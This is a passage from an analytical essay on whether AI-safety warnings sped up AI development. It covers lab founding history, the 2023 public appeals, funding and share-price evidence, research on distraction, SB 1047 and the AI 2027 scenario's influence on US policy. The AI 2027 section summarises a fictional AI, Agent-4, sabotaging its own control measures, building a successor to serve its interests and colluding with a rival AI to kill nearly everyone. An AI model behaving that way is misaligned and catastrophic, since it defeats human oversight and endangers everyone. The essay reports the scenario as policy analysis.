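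Without the advocates, DeepMind might have found another investor, or Hassabis and Legg might have gone to work at a university or at Google. Without DeepMind, Musk would have had less to fear and Altman less of a race to join. Without OpenAI, the Amodeis could not have left it to start Anthropic. Each company's founding depended partly on the one before, so if the introduction to Thiel was decisive for DeepMind, it was also partly responsible for the companies that followed. But at each step, other events could have led to a similar result. For example, a different billionaire might have funded a rival to Google, out of fear or just to compete for its business.

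In one plausible version of that world, Google is far ahead, with no rival to hurry it and little reason to release a chatbot that might hurt its search business. Powerful LLMs would have come later, perhaps by a year or by several. They would have belonged to one company, as Musk feared, and perhaps fewer people there would have worked on safety. In another version, none of the founders has read Yudkowsky, but Facebook, Microsoft and one or two Chinese firms are in much the same race, only a little behind the real one.

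Whether the founders sped up AI depends on what was holding it back in about 2015. If the field was short of brilliant people who would take AGI seriously, the cause that drew them to OpenAI for a fraction of their market pay probably brought the date of AGI forward. If the field was short of computing power, chip makers set the pace and the founders mostly decided which company would build it. Sutskever, who was as well placed as anyone to know, told Musk in February 2016 that the field lacked key ideas, and that computers might be too slow as well, "but we can't tell".

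## The public warnings of 2023, investment and public attention

When OpenAI and Anthropic raised their first money, few people outside the field had heard of AGI. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In spring 2023, AI safety advocates published two short appeals that made news around the world, and after that investors could hardly avoid the idea that AI might cause human extinction. If warnings ever gave LLM companies what Marcus calls "essentially free publicity", the effect should be visible from 2023 onward.

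### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4 (Stein-Perlman, 2023, *FLI open letter*). It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly (GBH, 2023).

The signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Pranksters added false names to the early list, but the institute told reporters that Marcus was a confirmed signatory. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reprints the list, including his name.

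No leading company paused. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't attribute this to the letter, which he thought lacked technical nuance. Google merged its two AI laboratories the same month to move faster. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, and Max Tegmark, who organized it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the companies to stop. He said executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

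Musk was starting a rival to OpenAI at the time. He registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter, and announced it publicly in July. Critics suspected that he wanted other developers to pause while he caught up. He gave a different reason in an April interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, saying that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because it would find them interesting. OpenAI had also been founded as a safer alternative to a company seen as dangerous, and Musk now saw OpenAI as the dangerous one.

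xAI did add to the world's supply of computing. It built a huge data center in Memphis called Colossus, and Musk later merged the company into SpaceX. According to Your AI Reference (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use it. So a man who feared AI paid for machines that now run Claude. The pause letter can't have prompted him, since he had registered the company first. Older warnings might have, though Musk also had a quarrel with OpenAI and a social network, Twitter, whose data he could use.

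The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second appeal on 30 May 2023. It was a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but Marcus did not.

The three chief executives had not signed the pause letter, which would have stopped their work, but they did sign the statement, which included no specific demands. This is some of the better evidence for Marcus's side, because it suggests they thought talk of extinction would do their companies little harm. It doesn't show that they expected to gain from such talk. All three had expressed the same fear years earlier, and refusing to sign would have been awkward.

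The warnings also led governments to take steps that could slow AI. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public judges risk, notes that the question of extinction reached the White House and 10 Downing Street in the months before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Britain and the United States then set up institutes to test new models. The tests were voluntary and probably did not delay any release by more than a few weeks.

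### Funding before and after the warnings

The table lists the main funding rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the best-known warnings. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above its revenue over the past year. A valuation is the price a funding round implies for the whole company.

| When | Warnings | OpenAI's funding | Anthropic's funding | Users and revenue |
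|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Feb 2023 | | About $10bn from Microsoft | About $300m from Google | ChatGPT has about 100m monthly users |
| Mar–May 2023 | Pause letter; extinction statement | | $450m | |
| Sept–Dec 2023 | | | Up to $4bn from Amazon and $2bn from Google | ChatGPT has 100m weekly users; OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $2bn |
| 2024 | Debate over California's SB 1047 | $6.6bn at $157bn | $4bn more from Amazon | Annualized revenue at year's end: OpenAI about $6bn, Anthropic $1bn |
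| Mar–Apr 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario | $40bn at $300bn | $3.5bn at $61.5bn | ChatGPT has about 500m weekly users |
| Sept–Dec 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Staff sell shares at $500bn | $13bn at $183bn | ChatGPT has 800m weekly users; annualized revenue at year's end: OpenAI about $20bn, Anthropic $9bn |
| Feb–May 2026 | | $122bn at $852bn | $30bn at $380bn, then $65bn at $965bn | Anthropic's annualized revenue reaches $47bn |
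| Sept–Nov 2026 | AI chiefs call for a slowdown | $11bn at $1.25tn | $119.5bn at about $1.5tn | Third-quarter revenue: Anthropic $17bn, OpenAI $10bn |

The table shows larger investments following the warnings, but nearly everything to do with AI grew over these years, so this pattern is weak support for Marcus's argument. Microsoft also made its $10 billion investment two months before the pause letter, and Anthropic announced its $450 million a week before the extinction statement.

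On 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, the market value of the chip maker Nvidia passed $1 trillion for the first time. The shared date is misleading because the timing was a coincidence, and Nvidia's sales forecast can explain the rise without the warning. Its shares had been climbing since 24 May, when the company forecast quarterly sales of about $11 billion and analysts had expected roughly $7 billion.

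Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction raised investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT excited investors and the resulting rush made more people worry about extinction. Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper also does not test its own explanation, though the order of events supports it.

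Anthropic's valuation offers a rough check, because it should have risen faster than the company's sales if warnings were persuading investors to pay for the prospect of AGI. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the terms of Anthropic's 2025 funding rounds, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* traces the company's annualized revenue from $87 million in January 2024. In March 2025 investors valued the company at about 60 times its annualized revenue at the start of that year. The multiple was a little under 37 in September 2025 and about 20 in May 2026. Multiples usually fall as a company grows, but these don't suggest that investors were becoming more carried away.

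The same check gives Marcus's argument more support for 2023. Amazon and Google promised Anthropic up to $6 billion that autumn, nearly 70 times its annualized revenue the following January. They were betting on Anthropic's future growth, and a belief that AI would soon be enormously powerful may well have made it easier for the company to raise the money. But both investors also had an ordinary business reason, since Microsoft's cloud business had OpenAI as a partner and they needed one with a comparable model. Amazon's deal made it Anthropic's main cloud provider and committed Anthropic to using Amazon's chips.

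### Better evidence than dates

Dates can rule out some explanations, but showing that warnings brought in money would take more evidence, such as investors' own reasons for investing, a comparison with companies that never spoke of extinction, or changes in share prices just after a warning.

The reasons investors give for investing mostly concern sales. PitchBook analysts (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need gross margins of 40 to 50 percent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation. A forecast of that much revenue assumes that AI will change a large part of the economy, but it doesn't require AGI, and it couldn't come true if AI caused human extinction.

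The company's own pitch is more mixed. On the website for its stock-market listing, Anthropic describes AI as "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", almost word for word the belief that Casey Mock accuses doomers of spreading. The site also gives quarterly revenue of $17 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. The roadshow video for investors has a chapter on frontier and safety research, along with chapters on the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb and the insurer AIG. Investors could have been responding to the claims about the technology or to the business results.

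A reputation for caution may also help Anthropic win customers like those, since a bank or an insurer wants a supplier that worries about things going wrong. If so, the warnings have earned Anthropic money. But some of those customers would otherwise have bought from OpenAI or Google, and winning a rival's customer doesn't by itself make AI arrive sooner.

Companies that dismissed the warnings also raised money. The French company Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, about four weeks after its founding and before it had a product. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is dismissive of talk of extinction or AGI. Cohere, a Canadian company, raised $270 million the same month. Swoboda and colleagues mention that its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, criticized the attention given to existential threats at Britain's summit. Both companies raised far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, but those two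 also had better models.

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab are a more closely matched pair. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and by spring 2025 it was valued at about $30 billion without having sold anything. It is the best example of what Marcus describes, since its whole pitch is that superintelligence is coming and somebody should build a safe one. But Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. It hadn't sold anything either, and it promised AI that customers could understand and adapt. It seems that famous former OpenAI executives could raise billions on any pitch, and that promising superintelligence may have increased the valuation further.

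Comparisons like these are flawed because a warning might raise money for every AI company. If Bengio's fears convinced a fund manager that AI was important, the manager could have invested in Mistral.

Event studies partly avoid this problem. They compare how a share moved in the few days around an event with how it would normally have moved, given the movement of the whole market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) did this for 29 releases of frontier models. Over the three days around a release, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1 percent. For 36 releases by less prominent developers, the gap was about 0.3 percent. So investors do respond to evidence of what AI can do, and respond more to the best models.

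Investors also pay attention to costs. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared two Chinese models that both came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek R1 was unusually cheap to train and run, and its release in January 2025 caused large falls in the shares of chip makers and data center companies, because investors thought the world might need fewer chips. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was priced roughly the same as the leading models, and the market reaction mainly affected rival Chinese laboratories. Both models showed that AI was powerful and that China had it, but this was not enough to raise chip makers' shares.

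Nobody seems to have run the same kind of study on warnings. It would be easy enough to list the dates of the main warnings, leave out days with big product or earnings news, and check whether AI shares beat the market on the remaining dates. Finding no effect wouldn't settle the matter, because investors may have absorbed the idea that AGI was imminent over years. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares until November 2026, so a study would have to rely on the share prices of their suppliers and partners.

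One recent warning did lower share prices. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and Musk and Altman agreed with him, the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.6 percent. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) put the day's losses at 3.4 percent for Nvidia and 5.3 percent for the memory maker Micron. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10 percent in Tokyo, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

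Free publicity should have made the shares rise. Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet did rise that day, but Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that this was because investors thought companies that spend heavily on AI might profit from spending less. Investors seem to have been trading on the prospect of fewer chip orders rather than the odds of extinction. A fund manager could own Nvidia because they believe everything the doomers say about AI's importance, and still sell when Nvidia's customers talk about slowing down. The fall therefore counts against a simple rule that warnings raise prices, but it leaves open whether years of such talk had helped to make the shares expensive in the first place.

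### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

AI shares fell much further in October and November, this time for reasons that had little to do with safety. Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, described the last week of October. Alphabet fell 13 percent in a day, its worst ever, after growth in search advertising slowed, partly because of Google's own AI answers. Amazon reported a plunge in free cash flow. Intel fell 29 percent after forecasting weak sales of personal computers, which had become more expensive because the AI boom drove up the price of memory.

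On 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. Nvidia fell 9 percent and its rival AMD 15 percent. Investors and analysts in Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) blamed higher interest rates, doubts about the return on AI spending, and the Democrats' victory, which they thought could delay data center construction. UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30 percent of the capacity planned for 2028 at risk. In *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, Oreskovic (2026) also linked the fall to voters' overwhelming rejection of data centers.

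One fund manager told Reuters that "the market's moving from the promise of AI to the price of AI." Investors had probably always cared about costs but worried less about them while borrowing was cheap. That explanation is more likely than the effect of doomers' publicity wearing off.

The slump affected the two companies differently. In October, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026). By November, it had raised about a third of that at a lower valuation, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Dina put OpenAI's annual revenue near $70 billion, but later reports of about $50 billion fit better with its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion.

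Anthropic went ahead with its listing, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The public sale raised $93.5 billion, and seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, invested another $26 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Most of the seven supply the chips or computing that Anthropic buys. The valuation of about $1.5 trillion was well below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. Trading began on 19 November. The next day, AI shares fell around the world despite the record sale, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026), but by 1 December Anthropic's shares were trading above $110.

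Anthropic, the company best known for warning about AI, thus raised the most money in the worst market for AI shares in over a year. The differences between its business and OpenAI's would explain this even if neither company had ever mentioned extinction. Anthropic's sales had overtaken OpenAI's, its typical customer was spending about nine times as much as a year before, and OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times larger than Anthropic's. Marcus might still take the result as confirmation of his argument.

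The warnings may have increased investment in AI in 2023, when investors were funding companies with few sales, but they probably had much less effect by 2026. The early investment matters more for acceleration because it determined who could afford to train large models. But ChatGPT gave investors a far more direct reason to invest that same year, and nothing in the record separates its effect from that of the warnings.

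### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Marcus also argues that present harms get too little attention "because unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention". Many critics made the same complaint in 2023. In a June editorial that year, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

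Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. The fourth read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. In the first experiment, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

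As expected, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distract people from immediate harms, they should also have lowered the ratings for those harms. The table gives the change compared with people who read nothing. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as a real effect.

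| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (0.00) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Their impact (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

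Only one of these changes clearly passes the test, and it contradicts the critics, since reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms. The only result that supports the critics is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, but it just misses the threshold and did not recur in a larger sample a month later. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

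This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about deepfakes, but it has limits. By 2024 the participants had lived through a year of extinction stories, so even those who read nothing in the study had already been exposed to them. Participants also gave their ratings straight after a single reading.

The bigger problem is that survey respondents don't have to choose between the two kinds of harm. They can rate both nine out of ten, whereas a committee chair has a fixed number of hearings and an editor has one front page. A survey of the public can't show how chairs and editors divide their attention. Hoes was careful about this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that attention to long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A more recent review,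 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly took the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and listed funding, expertise, regulators' attention and how institutions set their agendas as open questions.

The elections of November 2026 offer a little evidence about voters' priorities. After three years of talk about extinction, the AI issue voters had the chance to decide was data centers, and that issue frightened investors. One investor described to Reuters objections about the strain on the power grid and the water supply. Those are present harms, and opposition to them may slow AI more than the pause letter did.

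Some lawmakers also seem to have kept sight of present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The peers evidently thought such fears could distract policymakers.

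### California's SB 1047

Mock's example of distraction is the California bill SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and was meant to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

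Mock is right that the bill on catastrophe did not address present harms, such as fake pornographic videos of real people. But the same legislature, the only one Mock discusses, passed other bills that did. When Newsom announced his veto, he pointed out that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days. They dealt with sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material, the digital copying of actors, and the labeling of AI-generated images, among other things.

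SB 1047 may still have used up legislators' attention. It drew most of the press coverage and much of the lobbying, and a less distracted legislature might have written stronger rules on issues such as automated hiring, though nobody can check that directly. Marcus's support for the bill also complicates the two critics' common case. He urged Newsom to sign it because he thought that making developers responsible for serious harm was worthwhile whatever one believed about AGI.

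OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is some evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe was simply good for business. But they could have welcomed the talk while opposing the rules that came with it. The bill was vetoed, so it did not delay AI development.

### Criti-hype

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a seller's claims at face value. For example, a firm claims that its advertising software can control what people want, and a critic writes a book warning of mind control without checking whether the software works. The book makes the firm look more powerful than it is. The writer Cory Doctorow later did much to popularize the term.

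AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, similarly argues that warnings of extinction present flawed AI systems as all-powerful, encourage people to adopt them and strengthen the industry. It calls this a Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The institute even claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

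This is often a fair description of how people talk. The extinction statement wasn't based on tests of any product, and a reader in 2023 would have learned from it that AI was something like a nuclear weapon. But the AI Now Institute supports the claim about speed with examples of what people said, and names no investor or customer who acted on those statements. It also argues that companies' promises of AGI are central to their pitch to investors. If the companies were making those promises anyway, it's hard to tell how much the doomers added.

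Whether criticism counts as criti-hype also depends on whether the boast it repeats is false. Vinsel's targets were critics who exaggerated what products could do. When customers pay one company $17 billion in a quarter, its product must do a good part of what they want, and a critic who takes it seriously is less gullible than one who took self-driving cars seriously in 2016. That doesn't make the prediction of extinction true, but a critic who wants to dispute the hype now has to argue about what comes next, where both sides are guessing.

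The AI Now Institute argues that extinction warnings feed the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous AI from China, and that this has led to increasingly aggressive export controls. But the United States first broadly limited sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT and both public warnings. Keeping chips from Chinese developers also delays AI in China, even if the rivalry behind the controls speeds up work in the United States.

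## AI 2027 and the White House

Marcus thinks that warnings of imminent AGI helped convince the White House that LLMs were critical to the nation's survival. He has most directly blamed *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario, part forecast and part thriller, that the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published on 3 April 2025. It describes the United States and China racing to build superintelligence, which kills nearly everyone in one ending. Within two months, Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

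Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen used to run the Center for AI Policy, which advised politicians of both parties. Romeo Dean worked on the forecasts of computing power. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, and that other members of the team had later dates. He suggested reading the story as a fast scenario that the team couldn't rule out.

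### The story and its two endings

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By early 2026 its models have sped up its algorithmic progress by 50 percent. China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, so its government starts to bring the country's best researchers into a single project that summer. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2.

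A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which programs better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because programming was one of several things holding it back. By September Agent-4 outperforms human researchers, and the safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging the work meant to keep it under control. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with the Chinese project two months behind.

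In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own interests, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. Each country's AI then persuades its generals that the other side is building terrible weapons. The two AIs arrange a sham peace, and in 2030 the AI they jointly design kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

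In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker model that reasons in English, so that people can follow its thinking. To protect the company's lead, the president takes over the computing power of its five closest American rivals, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. The United States ends up with AI that does what people want, and makes a deal with China, whose AI doesn't. Humanity survives, though a small group of technology executives and officials holds most of the power.

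Racing causes the disaster in AI 2027, and Kokotajlo and colleagues described the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". But a China hawk would find a good deal to like in it. China steals the crucial technology, Chinese AI is dangerous in both endings, and the happier ending depends on concentrating American computing power in a single project.

The scenario also has no long pause that works. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said the team had tried to write an ending in which people took much longer to make AI safe, but gave up because they couldn't make the geopolitics believable. A reader in government could reasonably conclude that there was little point in planning for a long pause if people this worried about AI couldn't imagine one.

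### What Vance took from it

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's roundup of reactions. The team gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, and invited people who worked on AI policy to play a war game based on similar ideas. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project confirmed that its members talked to people in government, but ranked reaching particular powerful groups "maybe third" among its aims, after getting the ideas right and explaining them to a wide public.

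Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, published on 15 May 2025. Shortly afterwards, Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome for *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*. Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

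This supports Marcus's argument because it shows that the warning reached Vice President Vance, who read it and responded by talking about China. But Vance was already hawkish on China before he read it. ChinaTalk reported when he was running for vice president that he had supported the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, as a way to "break our reliance on China". He saw factory jobs and military strength as parts of the same problem. A guest on PBS recalled that in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out, Vance urged governments in Europe to talk less about guardrails and more about innovation.

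If anything, Vance sounded slightly more open to caution in May than in February. When a columnist raised the idea of a pause, he called it a good question rather than dismissing it. This is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, since he hadn't brought up the subject himself, but it suggests that the scenario could have made him more cautious or less cautious, or had too little effect to matter.

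In an undated conversation with the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Vance said that America was probably one or two years ahead in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent, according to The Blaze. He added that "six months is a lifetime" in AI, and that if China caught up, America might never regain its edge. Kokotajlo had also appeared on Beck's show, and the idea that a short lead could disappear for good is close to the scenario's plot. But a chip company would make the same argument to a vice president, and the advantages Vance listed sound more like industrial policy than a science fiction scenario.

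### Marcus's post of November 2025

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now forecast AGI "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated this as the end of a fantasy that the country had been basing its policy on. He said that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was furious at having been "sold a bill of goods".

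If Krishnan did feel that way, his anger is useful evidence for Marcus, because people rarely get angry about a forecast they never believed. But Krishnan was a venture capitalist before he joined the government, and the administration had little patience with doomers, so he might also have been glad to catch them in a mistake. His anger also doesn't show which policy he would have dropped had he known that AGI was more likely in 2030.

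Marcus repeated his judgment that scenarios like this one were "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic". He argued that when outsiders with a talent for science fiction say AGI is close, they distract people from the flaws in the companies' story and help the companies raise money. He added that the United States had built its "entire national policy (such as it is)" on an idea with no sound analysis behind it.

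Marcus has a point about the marketing. AI 2027 opens by citing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all predicted AGI within five years, and tells readers not to dismiss this as hype. It also predicts that OpenBrain will be worth a trillion dollars in 2026. The team also had a tie to the industry. Alexander's post names another member, Jonas Vollmer, whose venture capital firm had invested early in Anthropic.

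AI 2027 would still be an odd advertisement, because its fictional company, OpenBrain, hides what its models can do, ignores its safety team and helps to cause human extinction. OpenAI also did not need the scenario to raise its $40 billion that spring, because it had announced the funding three days before the scenario came out. In that announcement, OpenAI described the money as a step toward AGI.

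Marcus gives less support for his claims about national policy. He writes that many of the scenario's talking points had "resonated in Washington's talking points", but gives no examples. He also suspects that the White House was taking its cues from podcasts, and lists *All-In*, *Dwarkesh*, *Lex* and *Hard Fork*. He says these shows were enthusiastic about AI 2027 and wouldn't let him reply. Kokotajlo appeared on *Dwarkesh* and *Hard Fork*, but the project's early list of appearances doesn't include the other two. The scenario isn't needed to explain the link between *All-In* and the White House, because one of the show's hosts, the investor David Sacks, had become President Trump's adviser on AI.

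### The AI Action Plan

The best source on US AI policy is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. It describes AI as a contest for economic and military advantage, with China as the main rival. Most of its proposals would remove regulations, speed up permits for data centers and power lines, and help American companies sell AI to allied countries. It also proposes stricter enforcement of chip export controls.

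Unlike the scenario, the plan sets no date for AGI. It also doesn't cite the danger of losing control of AI as a reason to hurry or to slow down. When the White House released it, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, one of its signatories, gave prosperity and economic and national security as the reasons for winning. A government could give the same reasons for wanting to lead in almost any industry.

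Safety advocates got some of what they wanted. The plan calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for government tests of the most capable models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the warnings influenced the plan, that influence is at least as likely to be found in these passages as in the ones about China. The influence here would be toward caution, though probably not enough to delay anything.

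Timing is the main difficulty for Marcus's argument. Trump commissioned the plan in an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. He signed it on 23 January 2025, ten weeks before AI 2027 appeared, and gave officials 180 days to produce the plan. The decision to have a plan, and to aim it at American dominance, therefore can't have come from AI 2027, though the scenario could still have influenced the drafting. The Hoover Institution names the policy writer Dean Ball as the plan's primary staff drafter. Ball had followed the debate over AI safety closely and had opposed California's SB 1047, so he would have known the doomers' arguments without reading AI 2027.

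The plan is one of the measures in this history most likely to have accelerated AI, because developers were short of electricity and sites for data centers. Faster permits could allow new models to be released some months earlier. But this supports Marcus's argument only if the warnings led to the plan, and a similar plan would probably have appeared without AI 2027.

### The race before AI 2027

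American officials have talked about winning a race in AI for decades, and changed policy because of it several times before Kokotajlo's team wrote anything:

- In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute considers this a precedent for the current race and notes that the program failed even by its own standards.
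- In 2017 China's government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security, under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the government to stay ahead of China.
- In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act, and that October the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump stood beside Sam Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers for OpenAI.

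Marcus could answer that safety advocates were already working in Washington by then. Open Philanthropy, which had bought a board seat at OpenAI, paid to set up a research center at Georgetown University in 2019, and the center's staff studied how to restrict chip exports. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, sat on the commission and later worked in Biden's White House. This is better evidence that people worried about AI influenced race policy than anything in the history of AI 2027. But that influence doesn't depend on forecasts of imminent AGI, and the policy it most plausibly affected was meant to slow China down.

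The Trump administration's chip policy also shows how selectively it adopted the idea of a race. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, which the AI Futures Project took as a sign that the administration could sometimes listen to smart people about AI. In July, the month it published the Action Plan, the administration agreed to let the sales resume. In the AI 2027 scenario, China is behind mainly because it lacks chips, so an official who expected the scenario to come true in 2027 would hardly have let China buy more of them. Supporters of the sales argued that it was better for Chinese companies to depend on American technology, which is a reasonable view in a long commercial rivalry but a strange one if superintelligence is two years away.

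### Who told officials that AGI was near

In 2024 and 2025, safety advocates, the heads of AI companies, and people who wanted the United States to win a race for AGI said that it might be two or three years away. The three groups wanted the government to do different things.

Leopold Aschenbrenner was the best-known advocate of a national race. He had worked on safety at OpenAI, and in June 2024 he published "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays. It argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that whoever built superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, and that the United States therefore had to beat China. He expected the government to eventually run the project. Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, but he thought a secure American lead was the best protection against it.

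A critique in Lawfare argued that his conclusions depend on when AGI arrives. It cited surveys in which AI researchers estimated an even chance that AI could automate complex work like their own by 2060. If AGI came even a decade after 2027, the critique argued, "acts potentially made in desperation" to win the race would be unnecessary. This is close to Marcus's complaint, but its target openly wanted to speed up AI.

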